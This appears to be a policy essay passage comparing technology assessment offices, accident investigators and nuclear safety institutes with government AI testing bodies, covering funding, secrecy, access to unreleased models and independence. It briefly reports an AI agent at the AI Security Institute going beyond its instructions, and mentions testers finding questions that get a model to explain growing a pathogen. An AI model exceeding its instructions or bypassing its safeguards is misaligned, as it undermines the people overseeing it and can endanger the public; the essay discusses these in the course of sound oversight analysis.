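The technology assessment cases aren't independent, because European parliaments adapted the model of the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and learned from one another. Governments have copied each other even faster on AI. According to the OECD, bodies in six other countries followed the UK's model, so the seven similar designs are weaker evidence than seven separate decisions would be.

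Governments also choose a placement for reasons that affect how long the body lasts. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez suggest that institutes serving the public as well as parliament, such as TA-SWISS, are more likely to appear where many parties share power. In Switzerland, largely the same parties have governed together since 1959, so TA-SWISS has never faced a new majority intent on undoing its predecessor's work, as OTA did in 1995. Swiss coalition politics may explain its survival better than its placement in the academies does.

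Differences between political systems make it even harder to apply one country's lessons in another. Germany's parliament began discussing an office modelled on the American one in the 1970s, rejected the proposal in 1982 and settled on a contract with a research institute in 1990. Delvenne (2008), in *Nanotechnology in the framework of Parliamentary Technology Assessment*, lists several reasons why no European country could duplicate OTA. European parliaments had less power than Congress, less money and fewer analysts of their own, and in some countries ministers were also members of parliament. OTA advised committees that could rewrite a bill against the president's wishes, while an identical office in London would have advised committees that can't do this when the government has a secure majority.

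### Why technology assessment took root in some countries

Norman Vig and Herbert Paschen edited the standard early comparison, *Parliaments and Technology* (2000), which covers five European countries and the European Parliament. According to Delvenne's summary of their explanation, governments had long assessed technology for themselves, but from the 1970s legislators in several countries noticed that ministers were using their better information to rush measures through or to justify doing nothing. Parliaments wanted their own analysts to correct that imbalance.

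Legislators in many countries had the same complaint, but only some got an office. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez think a country first needed a strong research system, a public with both hopes and fears about technology, and a tradition of civic participation. Researchers in such countries began to assess technologies before any politician asked them to. Then a few determined legislators had to persuade a reluctant majority to pay for a service that the opposition could use too. Denmark was an exception because in the 1980s the opposition parties had a majority and forced a minority government to accept the board.

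*Expanding the TA Landscape* (Hennen, Nierling and Mosoni-Fried, 2016) covers places where technology assessment had not become established, which partly answers the complaint about case selection. Between February 2012 and March 2013, research teams studied documents and interviewed officials, scientists and others in Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Ireland, Lithuania, Portugal and the Belgian region of Wallonia. In most of them, governments were building up research to catch up economically, parliaments had little say in research policy, and there was less public argument about technology than there had been in Western Europe in the 1970s. Advice structures also kept changing, and every Hungarian government reorganised its own at least once in a four-year term.

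This explanation does not fit Wallonia well. The region had plenty of researchers in related fields, and its parliament had backed the idea in 2008, but it still had no institute. The teams were also trying to start technology assessment in the places they studied, so they were not neutral about its prospects.

Spain's experience suggests that timing matters as well. In *No Countries for Old Technology Assessment?*, Böhle and Moniz describe a senator's proposal that lapsed with the October 1989 elections. A later attempt won government support but had produced nothing by the March 2004 election. Böhle and Moniz also blame strict party discipline and a parliament that was weak compared with the prime minister, but they still thought Spain had what it needed. An LSE (2019) blog post reported that a new campaign had been through two general elections and a change of government in 18 months.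 Two years later Spain had its office, although nothing fundamental about its parliament had changed in that time, and it joined the European network, EPTA, in November 2021.

AI safety bodies began differently from technology assessment offices. Prime ministers and ministries created most of them quickly, without a long campaign by legislators, so few members of parliament have a personal stake in their survival. The people who knew how to test advanced models worked mainly for the companies that built them. The findings from Central and Eastern Europe may be more relevant, because a government trying to catch up in AI has reasons to treat testing as a luxury. South Korea's budget plan suggests that it may be doing so.

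### How testing differs from assessment

An AI tester needs access to an unreleased model, which only its developer can provide. When a technology assessment office studied cloning or nuclear waste, it could usually find another expert if one company refused to talk. OTA's board could subpoena documents and witnesses, but its analysts never had to run an unreleased product to find out what it did. Health technology assessment is the closest parallel, since it depends on drug companies' data. Because AI testers depend on developers, a body inside the executive has an advantage when access is voluntary, though a legal right of access would remove much of it.

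Secret information was a more familiar problem for OTA. OTA's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax spores, released upwind of Washington, could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, depending on the weather. Congress could debate that danger without learning how to make the spores. But the Pentagon removed three chapters from OTA's public report on missile defence, and OTA could do little about it.

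Secrecy is a harder problem for AI testers than for technology assessors because the test results themselves may be dangerous. If a tester finds the exact questions that get a model to explain how to grow a pathogen, publishing them would help an attacker. This favours a body with cleared staff and close links to the security services, which is easiest to arrange inside the executive. There is less reason to keep the conclusion secret, since a tester can report that a safeguard failed without saying how.

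No technology assessment office has had to pay for large amounts of computing. The German parliament spends roughly €2 million a year on its office, TAB, while the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 30 times as much. Ministries can find that much money more easily than most parliaments can. But the US Congress spends far more than that on its auditors, and a government could lend computing time to an arm's-length tester.

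When the Danish Board of Technology lost its public funding, it became a foundation and sold its services. AI testing is expensive, so if an AI tester had to do the same, its most likely customers would be the companies whose models it tests.

Technology assessment offices have often had to hurry, but not as much as AI testing bodies do. Bütschi and Almeida (2016), in *Technology Assessment for Parliaments*, report on two debates among European legislators and assessment practitioners. Legislators can have to respond at once to a subject that reaches parliament without warning, while assessment is better suited to long-term questions. The participants still wanted assessment to keep its focus on the long term, because they thought politics had too little of it.

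When an AI tester has two weeks before a model's release, the deadline favours a body whose director can start a test and report the result without a committee vote. Executive and arm's-length bodies can work that way. A parliamentary body could too, if legislators approved a programme of tests in advance and left the rest to the staff. OTA's board and the German rapporteurs kept tighter control than that.

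Test results also go out of date sooner than reports do. OTA could reissue its 1975 study of oil spills in 1990, but a finding about the best models' cyber abilities may be badly outdated within a year. A legislature that closed a testing body and changed its mind a year later would have to restart with old results and probably without its former staff. This favours whichever placement makes interruptions least likely, but there are too few cases to tell which one that is.

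Outsiders can check a technology assessment more easily than an AI test. Readers who distrust a report on gene editing can look up the studies it cites, but they can't try an unreleased model themselves and may not be allowed to see the test questions. They have to rely on the tester's reputation, so it matters more whether a minister or a company could have influenced the result. Of the arguments based on the nature of the work, this is the strongest for putting testers at arm's length, or at least for letting an outside auditor repeat some tests. Technology assessment offices also had to earn trust, but they could publish most of their evidence.

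### Accident investigators and nuclear safety institutes

Accident investigators also depend on companies for technical knowledge, but the law puts the investigators in a stronger position. The US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, asks airlines, manufacturers and unions to lend it specialists for each investigation. These specialists help gather facts and may comment, but the board's staff write the analysis. Companies may not send lawyers or insurers.

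Boeing tested these rules in 2024, when it talked to reporters about the investigation into a door panel that had blown off one of its aircraft. The board stopped sharing information from the investigation with Boeing but could still subpoena the company. By contrast, a company that voluntarily gives an AI tester access can withdraw it.

The board can't order anyone to follow its recommendations, but by its own count, recipients have acted on more than four in five. The transport secretary's duty to reply in writing probably helps, as does public attention after a crash.

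Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch also has a good reputation, although it sits inside the Department for Transport and its chief inspector reports to the transport secretary. International rules and British law protect its investigations from interference. The branch traces its history to 1915, so a body inside a ministry can last a long time and still reach its own conclusions. Ministers may find it easier to respect that independence because they rarely have a stake in what caused a particular crash, whereas they often have a stake in whether an AI company succeeds.

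Aircraft investigators usually start after people have been hurt. When the American board criticised the assumptions behind the safety assessment of Boeing's 737 MAX in September 2019, two crashes had already killed 346 people. Crashes are also public, so a government can't quietly ignore one, whereas only the tester and the developer may know about a flaw in an unreleased model. Investigations are slow, and many miss the international target of publishing a final report within 12 months.

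These bodies are therefore a better model for investigating AI incidents than for testing models before release. They also show a gap in the UK's arrangements. When an AI agent went beyond its instructions at the AI Security Institute, the institute published the investigation itself, whereas an airline would not be the official investigator of an accident involving its own aircraft.

Nuclear safety institutes look for dangers before they cause harm. France's Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN) grew out of a unit of the CEA, the state nuclear research body, which also developed reactors. South Korea's AI testers sit within a similar body today. A 2001 law provided for IRSN as a separate institute, which answered to five ministries and eventually had about 1,700 staff. The institute examined operators' safety claims, paid for experiments in research reactors and advised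 a separate regulator, which could stop a plant from operating.

IRSN's advice could cost the state a lot of money. In 2019 its experts and an outside panel favoured repairing eight faulty welds at a reactor under construction in Flamanville. EDF, the mostly state-owned company building it, wanted to leave the repairs until after start-up. The regulator refused, and EDF put the extra cost at €1.5 billion. IRSN supplied the technical judgement, but EDF acted on it because of the regulator's legal power.

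The institute stopped being a separate body a few years later. In February 2023 the French government, which planned to build new reactors, proposed merging it with the regulator to speed up decisions. Staff protested, and the National Assembly voted against the plan in March. OPECST, the French parliament's own technology assessment office, then recommended a merger in July, and parliament approved one in April 2024. The merged authority began work in January 2025. It still has to separate the staff who assess safety from those who prepare decisions, but the regulator no longer receives advice from an institution outside its control.

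Japan had a weaker arrangement. Its nuclear regulator belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and a technical organisation under the same ministry carried out inspections and analysis. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, a commission appointed by parliament concluded that the industry had captured the regulators. Japan set up a new regulator outside the economy ministry in 2012 and merged the technical organisation into it two years later.

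The French and Japanese cases are closer to AI testing than most technology assessment, because the experts needed access, expensive equipment and sometimes secret information. They suggest that putting testers under a ministry that promotes the industry is risky, and that technical advice has more effect when a regulator can act on it. But a nuclear institute examines a few reactor designs that stay in use for decades, and the national regulator can inspect every plant in the country. The UK institute examines models that change within months, mostly from American companies, and has no AI regulator to advise. The EU's AI Office has the powers of a regulator, so the French experience fits it better.

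### Which lessons carry over

The funding lessons of technology assessment apply almost unchanged to AI testing. Congress was able to end OTA's work by cutting its funding while leaving its statute in force, and it could do the same to an AI testing centre. Ulla Burchardt, who chaired the German parliamentary committee responsible for technology assessment, told Bütschi and Almeida's project that members of parliament get no recognition for such work at the next election. Polls show more public concern about AI, but that doesn't necessarily make voters loyal to the office that tests it.

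Political alliances pose a similar risk to both kinds of body. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez argue that an office that pushes for action alongside the current majority gains influence in the short term and may suffer for it when a new majority takes over. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has used the UK institute's warning to support his own international campaign. Another party might keep the institute and its findings, but might also see the institute as part of Burnham's project.

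Some of the most successful methods of technology assessment suit only the advisory part of an AI safety body's work. If party groups had to agree on which models to test, as they do on TAB's subjects in Germany, any group could block tests of a company it favoured. OTA listed policy options without recommending one. An AI safety body could do the same when advising on jobs or a new law, but not when a hospital asks whether a model's safeguards work.

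Public participation has the same limit. A panel of citizens, like the Danish one on genetic engineering, can help decide how much risk people should accept in return for a model's benefits, but engineers still have to find out how large the risk is.

Technology assessment history offers little evidence on whether an arm's-length body could obtain unreleased models, keep scarce specialists or report within days. The Rathenau Institute's 40 years of reports show that a buffer between ministers and analysts can last, but the institute never had to do any of those things. The record of parliamentary offices and the failure of early technology assessment units inside the executive are no better as evidence on these points.

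Opponents of OTA and the Flemish institute helped close them by arguing that other researchers could do the same work, which was often true. That argument should be less effective against government AI testers with access to unreleased models, because few other people outside the companies can test those models. It would become more effective if ministers decided that the private auditors companies hire under the White House accord could replace government testers.
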